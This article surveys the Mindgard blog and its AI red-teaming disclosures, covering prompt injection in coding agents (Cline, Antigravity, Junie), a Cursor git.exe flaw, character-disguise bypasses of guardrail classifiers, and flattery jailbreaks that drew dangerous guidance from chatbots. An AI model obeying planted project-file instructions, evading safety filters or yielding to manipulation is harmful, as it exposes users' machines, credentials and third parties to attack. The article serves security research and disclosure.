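# The Mindgard blog on AI red teaming and model vulnerabilities

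## What the Mindgard blog is and who writes it

The Mindgard blog is the company blog of Mindgard, which has offices in London and Boston and sells software for AI red teaming. Red teaming means attacking an AI system as an adversary would, to find its security weaknesses before others do. Most of the material on the site is about red teaming. The company's staff describe flaws they have found in other firms' AI products, including the chatbot ChatGPT and the coding tools Cursor and Google Antigravity. The site also has academic papers, practical guides, survey results and press releases.

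### From Lancaster to Boston

Peter Garraghan, a professor of computer science at Lancaster University, founded Mindgard in 2022. He told the magazine Verdict that he had realised about a decade earlier how serious attacks on AI could become. "AI is not magic," he explained. "It's still software, data and hardware." When Lancaster University announced the company's seed funding, it named two co-founders, Neeraj Suri, a fellow researcher in its computing school, and Steve Street, who ran the commercial side while Garraghan was both chief executive and chief technology officer. Suri has since left.

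In 2023 the company graduated from the Cyber Security Academic Startup Accelerator Programme (CyberASAP), which helps university researchers turn security work into businesses. The UK government's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport funded the programme, and Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, ran it. According to Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company*, the programme sped up Mindgard's move from research to market. Garraghan still directs research at an AI security laboratory at the university.

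Mindgard (2025) announced on 7 October that James Brear had replaced Garraghan as chief executive and that Garraghan would become chief science officer. Brear came from Swimlane, a firm that automates security work, and had previously led two other technology companies. In the same announcement, Mindgard said it was opening a US headquarters in Boston and introduced Rich Smith, a security researcher who had held senior posts at Duo Labs and Etsy.

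A slightly earlier hire probably mattered more for the blog. SecurityBrief UK's *Mindgard appoints industry veterans to lead AI security expansion* (2025) reported on 22 July that Aaron Portnoy had joined as head of research and innovation. Portnoy's background is in zero-days, flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. He ran the Zero Day Initiative, which buys such flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. He also designed and judged the first six rounds of Pwn2Own, a live contest with prizes for breaking into software, and co-founded Exodus Intelligence, which sells research on zero-days.

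Portnoy's job had changed by the time he signed the July 2026 post on Cursor, the blog's most combative software disclosure. AI Accelerator Institute's *Aaron Portnoy* lists him as chief product officer for a talk that June, and Mindgard's *Offensive Security for AI Systems & Agents* now lists Smith as vice president of research. Portnoy's author page on the blog still shows his old title.

Not everyone with an author page is a researcher. Fergal Glynn is Mindgard's chief marketing officer, and his job, as described on his author page, includes turning the research into guidance for practitioners. Checking the byline can help readers decide how to read a post.

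### What the blog publishes

Vulnerability disclosures are the posts that outsiders notice most. Each describes a flaw in a named product, usually with dates. A typical example is Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Code Execution via Prompt Injection* (2025), which covers a flaw in Cline, an AI agent that reads and writes program code. Mindgard's staff found the flaw on 24 August 2025, told the vendor three days later and published on 18 November. The attack used prompt injection, which means placing text in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows it as an instruction. The text was in a source code file, and analysing that file could lead Cline to run programs of the attacker's choice on the user's computer. Security researchers call this arbitrary code execution and rank it among the worst outcomes a flaw can have.

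Red Hat, the software company, illustrates prompt injection with a more familiar case. A customer asks a support chatbot an ordinary question, and the chatbot fetches an internal document to answer it. An attacker has planted that document, which contains a hidden instruction for the chatbot to ignore its policies and reveal secrets.

A second kind of post tests how chatbots behave when someone tries to talk them out of their safety rules. In 2026, Mindgard followed up on an investigation of ten chatbots that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate had published in March. It reported that persistent manipulation could get harmful guidance on violence out of all ten. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. Microsoft (2024) defines the term more broadly, as any technique that can make guardrails fail. The two definitions largely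 overlap. Under the narrower one, the attacker is normally the person typing, whereas in prompt injection the attack is in something the system reads.

A guardrail is a filter, often a separate classifier, that screens what goes into or comes out of a model. The firm often targets guardrails. The abstract for Portnoy's June 2026 talk reads, "we've yet to encounter a guardrail that we couldn't break". It describes this observation as anecdotal and gives no count of attempts, though it also includes a complaint that vendors' figures lack methodology.

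The academic work is older than either of these. Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) showed in *Model Leeching* how to copy part of a commercial model's ability without access to its inner workings. They asked ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo a large number of questions and trained a much smaller model on the answers. The queries cost $50, and 73% of the copy's answers were identical to the original's. They then used the copy to develop attacks that could also work on the original, which is one reason someone might steal a model this way. All five authors were at Lancaster, and only Garraghan also listed Mindgard as an affiliation. Lancaster and Mindgard still work together, most recently on a guardrail design called kNNGuard.

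The blog also includes guides. *The Top 10 AI Security Risks (and How to Defend Against Them)* goes through the 2025 edition of a list of risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues common software weaknesses, and matches Mindgard's own testing product to all ten entries. Other material covers compliance and includes a free checklist for American, international and EU rules on AI. The rest is company news, such as Brear's appointment in October 2025.

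The balance among these has changed considerably since 2023. *Model Leeching*, from September of that year, is a university paper about a weakness in language models generally, which no particular company had to fix. A year later, the site carried a lot of publicity and explanation. In October 2024, Mindgard's *Caveat Podcast* appeared on a page with other podcast interviews, news of an award, a guide to jailbreaks and a report on AI security. Disclosures began to appear at about the same time. IT Brief Australia's *Mindgard reveals vulnerabilities in Azure AI content safety* (2024) covered one on 31 October, about two ways to bypass the filters that Microsoft sells to protect AI applications. William Hackett, who co-wrote *Model Leeching*, signed the Mindgard post on it. The finding still concerned AI behaviour and was close to the academic work.

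From mid-2025, the blog increasingly covers ordinary software. *Disclosures*, Mindgard's separate register of findings, lists the firm's reports from that point on. Its unpublished entries include a buffer overflow in Microsoft's ONNX Runtime and several faults in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, both programs for running AI models. A buffer overflow is a type of memory error that security researchers were looking for decades before chatbots existed. The Cursor flaw also requires no jailbreak or prompt injection.

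The change fits both the timing of Portnoy's arrival and his expertise. It looks more sudden in the register than it was, because the register's chart starts after the Azure findings. Still, the blog began with papers about models, and much of it now covers bugs in the products around them, which is roughly what Garraghan's remark about software, data and hardware would lead readers to expect.

### "The Mindgard Philosophy"

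Mindgard sets out its approach in *The Mindgard Philosophy*, which starts from the claim that conventional application security could not deal with AI, because AI systems behave probabilistically and keep changing. A traditional program normally does the same thing each time it is given the same input, but a language model may refuse a request one day and grant a rewording of it the next, so a tester learns little from trying one wording.

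The first of four principles is to operate as real attackers do, which includes studying a target before touching it. The second is to test whole systems and not only models, because companies are connecting AI to internal tools and customer data, and an intruder mostly wants the AI as a way to reach those. The third is to keep doing research, on the grounds that nobody has solved AI security yet. The fourth is to prioritise findings with real security impact, such as account takeover, unauthorised access to data and remote code execution.

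In that fourth principle, Mindgard also criticises competitors, many of whom it says concentrate on "content and safety issues that have minimal relevance to real security threats". This seems inconsistent with the blog's own chatbot tests, which are about content and safety. Mindgard could answer that, in the same document, it describes manipulation of an AI's behaviour as a new way to attack systems and includes getting past guardrails among the results it looks for in testing. Whether that covers a chatbot that merely says something terrible is disputed, and not all the affected companies have agreed with Mindgard.

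The method has three phases, which the firm calls recon, plan and attack. For example, suppose a garden furniture shop has a support chatbot that can look up orders in the customer database. The shop asks a tester to examine the chatbot, and the tester opens two dummy accounts, for Ann and Ben, each with a made-up address.

Recon means finding out what the system is and what it can reach. Logged in as Ann, the tester asks harmless questions about what the chatbot can do and what it needs to find a parcel. The tester learns that the chatbot takes an order number, fetches the record and reads all of it, including the delivery note the customer typed at checkout.

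In the planning phase, the tester uses those details to identify possible weaknesses to check. The chatbot might fetch any order whose number it receives, without checking who is asking. It might also follow instructions in a delivery note. Because the note is text from a stranger, it should be subject to a trust boundary, the point at which software should stop treating outside material as safe.

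The tester then attacks the assistant by asking about Ben's order number while still logged in as Ann. The tester also edits Ann's delivery note to tell the assistant to end its next reply with the word "marigold", and asks when Ann's bench will arrive. If the assistant reveals Ben's address, the shop is leaking customer data. If "marigold" appears, prompt injection works, and a hostile customer could try a more harmful instruction.

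Testing the language model alone would have found neither problem, because without the database it has no addresses to leak and no delivery notes to read. Much of the fix must also be made outside the model. The database should not return Ben's record to anyone logged in as Ann, however the chatbot phrases the request. This example is the best argument for the firm's second principle, and it doesn't require trusting Mindgard's claims about its own product.

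### How a finding reaches the public

When Mindgard's staff find a flaw in another company's product, they must decide whom to tell and when. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period. This gives the vendor time to repair the product before criminals learn of the flaw, and the deadline gives it a reason to act quickly.

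Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets out how the firm reports flaws to vendors and makes them public. Mindgard sends the vendor a report with steps to reproduce the flaw and asks for an acknowledgement within seven days. If the vendor doesn't respond to at least three attempts over 30 days or more, Mindgard may bring in an outside coordinator and will move towards publishing. The policy names the blog as the place of publication. An executive, typically the head of research, approves each disclosure, and routine ones go out without a lawyer's review. Work for paying customers is governed by their contracts instead of the policy, so the flaws disclosed on the blog are mainly in products that nobody hired Mindgard to test.

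The policy is less clear about the deadline. In one passage Mindgard commits to 90 days, and in a later one it says it will publish 30 days after its first report. The shorter limit may be meant for vendors that never reply, since it comes straight after the passage about them, but the wording does not restrict it to them. Mindgard also reserves the right to change the timeline at its sole discretion. In the Cline case, 83 days passed between report and publication.

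A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The number lets everyone who discusses or repairs a flaw be sure they mean the same one. Mindgard can request a CVE but is not authorised to assign one. Many large vendors can assign CVEs for their own products. A bug bounty is a vendor's programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. A report of a genuine flaw can still earn nothing, or get no further, if the programme's rules exclude that type of problem.

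When private reporting fails, the finder can turn to full disclosure, publishing the details of a flaw whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Users learn that they are exposed and can protect themselves, but attackers learn about the flaw at the same time. In Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, published on 14 July 2026, Portnoy called full disclosure "the nuclear option" and used it 211 days after first reporting the flaw to Cursor.

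## Flaws in AI coding tools and the dispute with Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Its maker, Anysphere, based it on Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), and Mindgard said more than a million people used it each day. The flaw that Portnoy published was in how the editor found Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to their code.

### How opening a folder ran a program

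Developers usually share code as a repository, a folder with a project's files and the history of their changes. When someone opens one, Cursor looks for Git on the computer so it can run a short command to find the project's top folder. On Windows, it also searched the project itself. If the top folder contained a file named git.exe, Cursor ran it without asking, and ran it again periodically while the project stayed open.

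Mindgard showed this with the Windows Calculator. Its researchers renamed the program git.exe, put it in a repository and opened the repository in Cursor. Calculator then launched repeatedly. An attacker would use a malicious program instead. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that such a program runs with the developer's own permissions, so it can reach their source code, login keys and cloud accounts.

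Security researchers call this weakness an untrusted search path. A program searches for a helper by name in several places, one of which holds files from a stranger. This mistake is easy to make on Windows because when a program tries to run "git" without giving its full location, Windows may search the current folder before the folders where software is installed. Garraghan told The Hacker News that this was the more likely explanation for Cursor's behaviour, though Mindgard had not verified it. He was more confident that VS Code doesn't do the same thing and that Cursor's developers had introduced the behaviour.

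The fix is to run Git from its full path, for example C:\Program Files\Git\cmd\git.exe, and to reject any copy inside the opened folder, so that a planted git.exe never runs.

### From private report to publication

Mindgard found the flaw on 15 December 2025 and reported it the same day to Cursor's published address for security reports. It followed up three days later. On 13 January it asked on LinkedIn whether anyone knew a contact at Cursor, and Cursor's chief information security officer replied two days later. An automated system that should have invited Mindgard to Cursor's private bug bounty programme on the HackerOne platform had failed. Cursor promises on its security page to acknowledge reports within five business days, but it took a month to acknowledge this one.

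Mindgard resubmitted the report through HackerOne. The programme's reviewers closed it the next day as out of scope and "informative", a label for reports that show no security impact. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the flaw and reopened the report that same day, 16 January. By 20 January, HackerOne had confirmed that Cursor had the details.

Mindgard then asked for updates on 16 February, 3 March and 1 April, and wrote directly to the security chief on 17 March. Cursor did not reply. Mindgard told HackerOne on 1 June that it intended to publish, and did so on 14 July.

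The Hacker News found that on 13 February Cursor had published an advisory for a different Git-related flaw, which the security firm Novee had reported and Cursor had fixed. Three days later, Mindgard sent the first of its unanswered requests. A general breakdown in Cursor's security work therefore probably doesn't explain the lack of replies. It seems more likely that the early "out of scope" ruling continued to affect how the report was handled, even after HackerOne had reopened it.

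Mindgard's July post also gives two figures for how many new versions the flaw survived, "197+" in one passage and "more than 70" in another. The higher figure may include every build and the lower one only the larger releases, but Mindgard doesn't explain the difference.

The gap in Mindgard's testing matters more. Its last dated check was on 30 April, against version 3.2.16. By publication Cursor had reached 3.11, which is a later version even though the number looks lower, and Garraghan confirmed to The Hacker News that Mindgard had not tested anything newer than 3.2.16. The post's phrase "latest tested version" was accurate but easy to misread as "latest version". Anyone with a Windows computer could have repeated the Calculator test in a few minutes, and Mindgard should have done so before publishing an unfixed flaw.

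### Mindgard's case

Mindgard made its fullest argument in a second post, *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response*, after Cursor responded publicly. Mindgard argued that developers routinely open code from strangers to review a change, reproduce a bug or evaluate a project, and they expect to be able to open a folder just to see what is in it. If opening the folder also runs a program, they can't inspect a project before deciding whether to trust it.

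The makers of other Git tools had already accepted responsibility for fixing this kind of flaw. In 2020, the makers of Git Credential Manager Core, which stores developers' logins, fixed a flaw that could let a planted git.exe run through it. The researchers who demonstrated that flaw had also used a renamed Calculator. Git's release notes describe a similar problem from 2025 in Git GUI, a graphical program for using Git, where Windows could find a planted sh.exe inside the project. That flaw received a CVE even though the user had to choose a menu item before anything ran, while Cursor's flaw only required the user to open a folder.

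Mindgard also criticized the protection that Cursor recommends, Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Mindgard reported, citing Cursor's documentation, that the setting is off by default. Restricted mode also disables the AI features, which are the reason to use Cursor. A developer who decides to trust a project goes back to normal mode, where the planted file could run.

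Mindgard added that Cursor had not shown that restricted mode stops the Git search. This criticism is fair, but Mindgard had not tested that either. Cyber Security News' *Critical Cursor 0-day Vulnerability Enables Arbitrary Code Execution Attacks* describes a test on Trae, another AI code editor, which kept looking for git.exe inside an untrusted folder even with Workspace Trust on. This is a reason for doubt about Cursor, but Trae is a different product, and looking for a file isn't the same as running it.

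### Cursor's case

Cursor responded on its forum on 15 July with *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), which relies on the idea of shared responsibility. The idea is familiar from cloud computing, where the provider secures the machines and customers secure what they put on them. Cursor's customers choose which repositories, prompts and tools to bring in, and Cursor gives them controls for managing that trust boundary. Its bug bounty generally doesn't cover attacks that require something malicious to be inside that boundary already.

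There is a good argument for this. Repositories often contain build and test scripts that developers run, so someone who downloads a hostile project and presses "build" gives it control of the computer, however the editor handles git.exe. Someone has to decide whether to trust the source, and the customer knows far more than Cursor does about where a project came from. A bounty program that covered every way a hostile project could do harm might have to pay out indefinitely.

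Cursor also stressed that the attack worked only on Windows, and only if the project already had a malicious file with exactly that name in its top folder. Workspace Trust was available, and companies could enforce it on all their machines. Cursor accepted that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner" and said it was changing its process.

The security firm Cymulate had also reported the weakness in several AI tools, in findings published on 4 June and summarised by The Hacker News. GitHub's command-line assistant ran a planted git.exe before asking whether the user trusted the folder. GitHub paid a bounty but rated the problem low. Google agreed that the flaw in its Gemini tool was valid but had not released a patch when Cymulate published. OpenAI closed the report on its Codex app, reasoning that anyone able to replace git.exe already controls the system. However,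 the attack adds a file to a project and does not replace the installed Git. Cursor rejected the report on its command-line tool.

Cursor's position was therefore not unusual, though the companies had not settled the matter. The problem of hostile projects also kept growing. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) covered eight flaws in how seven coding agents handle Git settings, four of them unpatched.

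### Where the two sides actually disagree

Mindgard and Cursor disagree in part about whether a flaw outside a bounty's scope still needs fixing. Mindgard accepts that a vendor may decide what it pays for, but objects that Cursor treated a question about customers' safety as one about bounty eligibility. Cursor later fixed the flaw without ever bringing it into scope, which supports Mindgard on this point.

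Cursor handled another firm's report in much the same way that summer. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw in Cursor's command-line agent that Manifold Security reported on 20 July. Cursor fixed the main part of the flaw within three days, then closed the report as informative and published no advisory. Manifold replied that the product is meant for cloning repositories, and that an earlier Cursor flaw with the same precondition had received a CVE and a high severity rating.

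So Cursor's engineers can still fix a flaw that is "out of scope", but the company may not tell users. One customer described the result in a Cursor forum thread, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*. Their security team had paused use of Cursor after the news broke, and the customer could find no official statement of which version was safe.

Responsibility for untrusted projects is harder to assign, though Mindgard had the better argument. Cursor is right that customers must make some of these decisions, but they can only do so if the software gives them the choice. With Workspace Trust off, a developer had no way of knowing that opening a folder would also run a program. If Cursor had turned the setting on by default and shown that it blocked the Git search, the shared-responsibility argument would have been much stronger.

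The remaining disagreement is over when publishing an unfixed flaw protects people. This flaw was so simple that attackers could learn everything they needed from a single sentence. Mindgard also gave users workarounds, though many developers will never have read them. It advised companies to block the file by name and location with Windows' own controls, and everyone else to open unfamiliar projects only in a disposable virtual machine.

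In favor of publication, Cymulate had already made the trick public, and seven months of private reporting had produced no visible progress. Cursor replied publicly the day after Mindgard published and had a fix by August. Publication probably contributed to the fix, though the timing doesn't prove it. On 17 July the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed a demonstration of the attack but no known use of it by criminals. Publication looks justified on this evidence, though the case would be stronger if Mindgard had tested the current version first and if its timeline showed a final warning to Cursor as well as to HackerOne.

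### The CVE and the date of the fix

VulnCheck, an outside company authorised to assign CVEs, published CVE-2026-63093 on 17 July and credited Mindgard. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 on version 3.1 of CVSS, the standard severity scale, and 8.7 on the newer version 4.0. The 3.1 score counts opening the folder as an action by the user, so it is slightly more cautious than Mindgard's "no user interaction". VulnCheck's separate advisory lists versions up to 3.2.16 as affected, but that was the last version Mindgard had tested, so the limit is not evidence that the next version was safe.

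Press accounts disagree about when Cursor fixed the flaw. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, wrote that Cursor had silently patched it just before Mindgard published. According to Cyber Security News, Cursor told reporters that it had fixed the flaw on 13 July. If that is right, Mindgard announced the flaw as unfixed the day after Cursor had fixed it.

Cursor's other statements are hard to reconcile with a fix on 13 July. It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* quotes a spokesperson telling the news site Dark Reading, "I can confirm we are addressing this", which describes work in progress. Cursor's original statement of 15 July defended its position and mentioned no fix, which would be a strange omission for a company facing criticism if it had fixed the problem two days earlier. The Hacker News also gave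 version 3.11, from 10 July, as the current release at that point.

The best independent evidence for an earlier fix is a test by the forum customer, who found that a recent build no longer ran the planted file even with Workspace Trust off. The customer did not give the build number or test date. The test suggests that the fix reached users before Cursor confirmed it on the forum, but not that it reached them before 14 July.

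In August, Cursor updated its statement to say that the editor now starts Git from a checked, exact path and rejects any copy in the opened folder, and that users should install version 3.13.25 or later. In the customer's thread, Cursor confirmed that this changed how the editor searches for Git and was separate from Workspace Trust, and it called the criticism of its communication fair. Version 3.13 came after 3.11, so the earliest release Cursor recommends is later than Mindgard's post. Cursor may have made some change on 13 July, as it told reporters, but in its forum statements it neither mentions that date nor names a version released then. The August statement covers only operations in the editor, so it doesn't settle Cymulate's complaint about the command-line tool.

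### Google Antigravity

Eight months before the Cursor post, Mindgard had a quicker and messier dispute with Google. Google released Antigravity, an AI code editor also based on VS Code, on 18 November 2025, and Mindgard reported a flaw in it the next day.

A project in Antigravity can include a file of rules for the AI agent, and Google's built-in instructions required the agent to follow these rules without exception. In Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), the researchers wrote a rule that made the agent copy a settings file from the project into a folder that Antigravity reads whenever it starts. They chose the agent's file-editing tool because its other tools might have asked the user for permission. A message as simple as "hi" from the user was enough to trigger the copying. From then on, Antigravity ran the attacker's command at every launch, even with no project open. Reinstalling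 the editor didn't help, because the settings file stayed behind and the new installation read it.

The user first had to mark the project as trusted. But in Mindgard's test, declining left the agent loading forever, so anyone who wanted to use the product had to agree.

Google's answer changed several times within a week. On 20 November it said it was investigating, and on 21 November it closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", saying it already knew about the issue. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the wording of its public list of known issues. Mindgard published its post that day, six days after first reporting the flaw. Late that evening, Google said it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. Google's first impression was that the flaw didn't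 merit a reward.

Under the usual definition, this was prompt injection, because a stranger's text in the project became an instruction to the AI. Mindgard insisted it was not, since Antigravity treats the rules file as a legitimate source of instructions. Mindgard had a stronger argument about Google's list. The entry on running code invited new reports if an attack worked with automatic terminal commands switched off, and Mindgard's attack did.

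Neither *Forced Descent*, which Mindgard last updated on 8 December 2025, nor the firm's short record of the case, *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025), gives a date for a fix. The fix dated 28 February 2026 was for another flaw, in Antigravity's file-search tool find_by_name, which was reported to Google on 7 January. The Hacker News attributes that finding to Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, though some sites credit Mindgard.

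### JetBrains Junie

The JetBrains case went much more smoothly. Junie, the AI agent in JetBrains' programming tools, also reads a guidance file from the project. Portnoy found that a hostile guidance file could tell Junie to run a command in the background without the usual request for the developer's approval. In his demonstration, Junie sent out the contents of a file where developers often keep passwords and access keys. According to Mindgard's *From Project Guidance to Command Execution*, he reported the flaw on 13 November 2025 and JetBrains fixed it 28 days later, on 11 December. The flaw was assigned CVE-2026-41153, and Mindgard published its findings on 18 May 2026.

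### Mindgard against its own policy

Mindgard's disclosure policy sets deadlines of 30 and 90 days, and the firm met neither in any of these cases. It waited 186 days with JetBrains. A fix was available for most of that time, so the delay did little harm beyond giving users no reason to update quickly.

The longer deadline for Cursor passed on 15 March. The policy allows extensions for vendors that show real progress, and Cursor had shown none, yet Mindgard waited another four months before publishing. This makes it difficult to accuse the firm of publishing too quickly. The delay is also hard to reconcile with Portnoy's argument that users deserved to know, since they deserved it just as much in March. Portnoy wrote that full disclosure was for cases where every other path had failed, but Mindgard's timeline shows no approach to an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC, which the policy suggests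 for vendors that don't respond. That step is optional, and HackerOne was already acting as a go-between, but Mindgard could still have tried it.

Mindgard's disclosure about Antigravity is the hardest to defend. Its policy allows faster disclosure if there is evidence of active attacks, a severe safety risk or widespread abuse, and even then provides for limited guidance to defenders. Mindgard reported no attacks and published the full method. The policy also lets Mindgard change any timeline at its sole discretion, but a clause that broad would excuse any timing. The policy may also have been worded differently in November 2025. Mindgard's better defence is that Google had called the behaviour intended, and there is little point in waiting for a fix the vendor has refused to make. But Google had reopened the report four days before Mindgard published, and waiting a few more days would have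 shown whether Google meant to act.

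## Chatbot safeguards and whether harmful output is a security flaw

Before Mindgard's researchers turned to coding tools, they mostly attacked guardrails. Their first disclosure to get much press coverage, in October 2024, was about two filters in Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service. AI Text Moderation screens for hateful, sexual or violent material, and Prompt Shield screens for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

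### Testing the filters

In Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, researchers put both Azure filters in front of ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo and disguised harmful text by altering characters or swapping words. Prompt Shield caught 89.03% of a set of undisguised jailbreak prompts. Four of the five character changes cut that detection rate by between 78% and 100%, while the fifth raised it to nearly 100%. Word changes cut the rate by at most 13%.

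The figures for Text Moderation are harder to interpret. Mindgard gives its normal accuracy as 90% on 1,000 forum posts, 109 of which were hate speech, but doesn't say whether this is the share of hateful posts it caught or the share of all posts it classified correctly. By the second measure, a filter that let everything through would have scored 89.1%. SecurityInfoWatch's *Security vulnerabilities detected in Microsoft's Azure AI system filters* reported that detection by Text Moderation fell from 90% to 19.37%. But 19.37% exactly matches the figure from Mindgard's numbers for one of the attacks on Prompt Shield, so the article probably attributes the result to the wrong filter.

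Mindgard says Microsoft acknowledged the first report within three days, rated the problem moderate and had strengthened the filters by October 2024. The post dates public disclosure to 18 June 2024, but the register entry, Mindgard's *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024), lists 24 June. Mindgard warned that attackers could use the bypasses to reach confidential information and internal systems. However, it tested only whether the filters raised an alert. Whether an attacker could get further depends on the model's answer and what the application can access, so "moderate" seems a fair rating.

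A persistent attacker has a good chance of getting past a filter like this, even without disguising the requests. If the filter catches 89% of attempts and each attempt is independent, at least one in ten attempts gets through about 69% of the time (1 − 0.89^10). Real attempts aren't independent. Ten rewordings of one request may all fail for the same reason, though an attacker can also learn from each failure. The model behind the filter may refuse too. If it refuses nine in ten of the requests that reach it, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts drops to about 10%.

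In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) extended the work to six filters: one each from Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Vijil, and two versions of one from Protect AI. They disguised 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks in twenty ways and counted how often each filter classified the result as harmless; the most successful disguise worked every time.

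The averages varied far more than a reader would expect from that headline. Protect AI's first filter missed 77% of prompt injections with altered characters, while its second version missed only 20%. But the second version missed 68% when the researchers altered words instead. Meta's filter had the opposite weakness, missing 70% with altered characters and under 3% with altered words. Some of the misses also had little to do with the alterations. Microsoft's filter missed 13% of jailbreaks with altered words, hardly more than the 11% of unaltered jailbreaks it had missed in 2024.

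Hackett and colleagues told the vendors about the techniques between February 2024 and April 2025, and all of them agreed to publication. The results apply to the filters used at that time. Developers now protect their strongest models with more layers of defence. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with classifiers that block some harmless requests about hacking in order to catch more of the dangerous ones. The company also uses access controls and monitoring. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) concluded that jailbreaks will persist, but that good defences can make them much harder.

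### Claude and Snapchat's chatbot

A CNN investigation in March 2026 found that eight of ten chatbots gave advice on planning a school shooting. The exceptions were Claude and Snapchat's My AI. Mindgard's *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks*, published on 5 May 2026, describes a conversation of about 25 turns in which a tester used flattery and misdirection until Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced unrequested instructions for an explosive. A day later, Mindgard's *CNN investigation found eight of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning* reported that both Claude and My AI had given guidance on attacking a school. My AI did so when the tester presented the request as an exercise.

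Mindgard's claimed total of ten combines its own results for two chatbots with CNN's results for eight others. Mindgard says its conditions were different and more adversarial, so the ten results don't come from one test. The second post lists the Claude model as Sonnet 4.5 in one place and 4.6 in another, and gives no version for My AI. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Fable 5, which neither post covers.

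Snap, Snapchat's owner, replied in less than a day. The only reply from Anthropic that either post records was an apparently automated message on 17 April about appealing against an account ban. Mindgard answered the same day that it was reporting a safety problem through the address Anthropic gives for that purpose. Mindgard says it followed up five times in two weeks, though its timeline lists only two messages.

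Anthropic handled this badly, because a company that invites safety reports should make sure somebody reads them. It has since opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks, but says the programme is for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, so a report about explosives in an older model would still have to go elsewhere.

Mindgard's own timing is open to criticism too. It found the problem on 7 February, reported it 69 days later, and published 18 days after reporting it. Its disclosure policy gives vendors that don't respond 30 days. The policy makes an exception for severe safety risks, but that is hard to invoke after waiting ten weeks to report the problem.

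### Whether it counts as a security flaw

Snap's security team told Mindgard that the behaviour "may not be ideal" but was not a direct security vulnerability affecting Snapchat's users or infrastructure. The team said Snap warns people before they use My AI that the chatbot tries to avoid harmful answers but may not always succeed. Snap then closed the report as informative, the same label reviewers first gave Mindgard's report on Cursor.

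It is reasonable to distinguish a jailbreak like this one from an ordinary security flaw, which gives an attacker something that a system's owner or another user wanted to protect, such as a password or control of a computer. Here the person typing gets the text they wanted, and nobody's account or data is exposed. A security team has no obvious patch to write, and the people who train the chatbot may be better placed to fix the problem.

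Mindgard replied that a disclaimer doesn't materially reduce the danger. In its view, the issue is whether someone can manipulate the system into producing what its own safety rules forbid. It also answered the objection that such information is already online. Mindgard argued that most of what people ask chatbots for is online too, yet nobody concludes that chatbots are useless for ordinary tasks.

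Mindgard is right about the disclaimer, because a warning helps a user who might trust a bad answer but doesn't stop one who wants it. Snap's definition also leaves out third parties, who are the people most at risk here. Snap may still be right that the report shouldn't have gone to its security team, but someone still needs to deal with it. Mindgard's account doesn't mention Snap passing the report to anyone else or planning to change the chatbot.

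In its own philosophy, Mindgard separates content problems from security flaws much as Snap does, and criticises competitors for dwelling on content and safety. Neither May post reports an account takeover or unauthorised access to data, the kind of finding Mindgard puts first. The tester did get My AI to reveal its system instructions, the standing text that guides a chatbot's behaviour, but Anthropic doesn't consider that a cybersecurity risk and publishes Claude's instructions.

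The philosophy and the posts are easier to reconcile if the posts are about manipulation and the harmful text is only evidence of it. If a user can flatter the garden furniture shop's chatbot into breaking its rules, and the shop relies on those rules to protect customers' addresses, the same weakness can lead to a data breach. Mindgard hints at this when it advises businesses to test AI within their own products. Its testers could have shown this directly by manipulating a chatbot with access to dummy customer records.

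As written, the posts are safety research, and Mindgard reported them to the vendors as such. They are compatible with the philosophy if it is read as a statement of priorities. However, they greatly weaken Mindgard's complaint about competitors, since the company does the same kind of work and promotes it prominently.

Harmful output is sometimes a security problem in itself. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported that the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models over concerns that people could get them to reveal software flaws. A jailbreak of that kind could help someone break into computers, so even Mindgard's strictest definition of a security threat ought to include it.

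### What a few conversations can show

One successful conversation proves that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. The rate could be one in two or one in two thousand. Mindgard says the school guidance from Claude came after "only a few rerolls", meaning the tester had Claude regenerate its answer a few times. It doesn't give the exact number or say how many other attempts failed.

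The posts also can't establish why Claude gave way. Mindgard blames Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should behave, because the constitution says that Claude deserves respectful treatment. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require comparing many conversations that include the flattery with many similar ones that don't.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a test of that sort at the Wharton School, described in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. Each request came in two closely matched versions, only one of which used a principle of persuasion. They tested seven principles and ran 500 conversations for every combination, for a total of 126,000. An AI judge graded the answers as refusal, partial help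 or full help, and the researchers checked its grades against those of two people.

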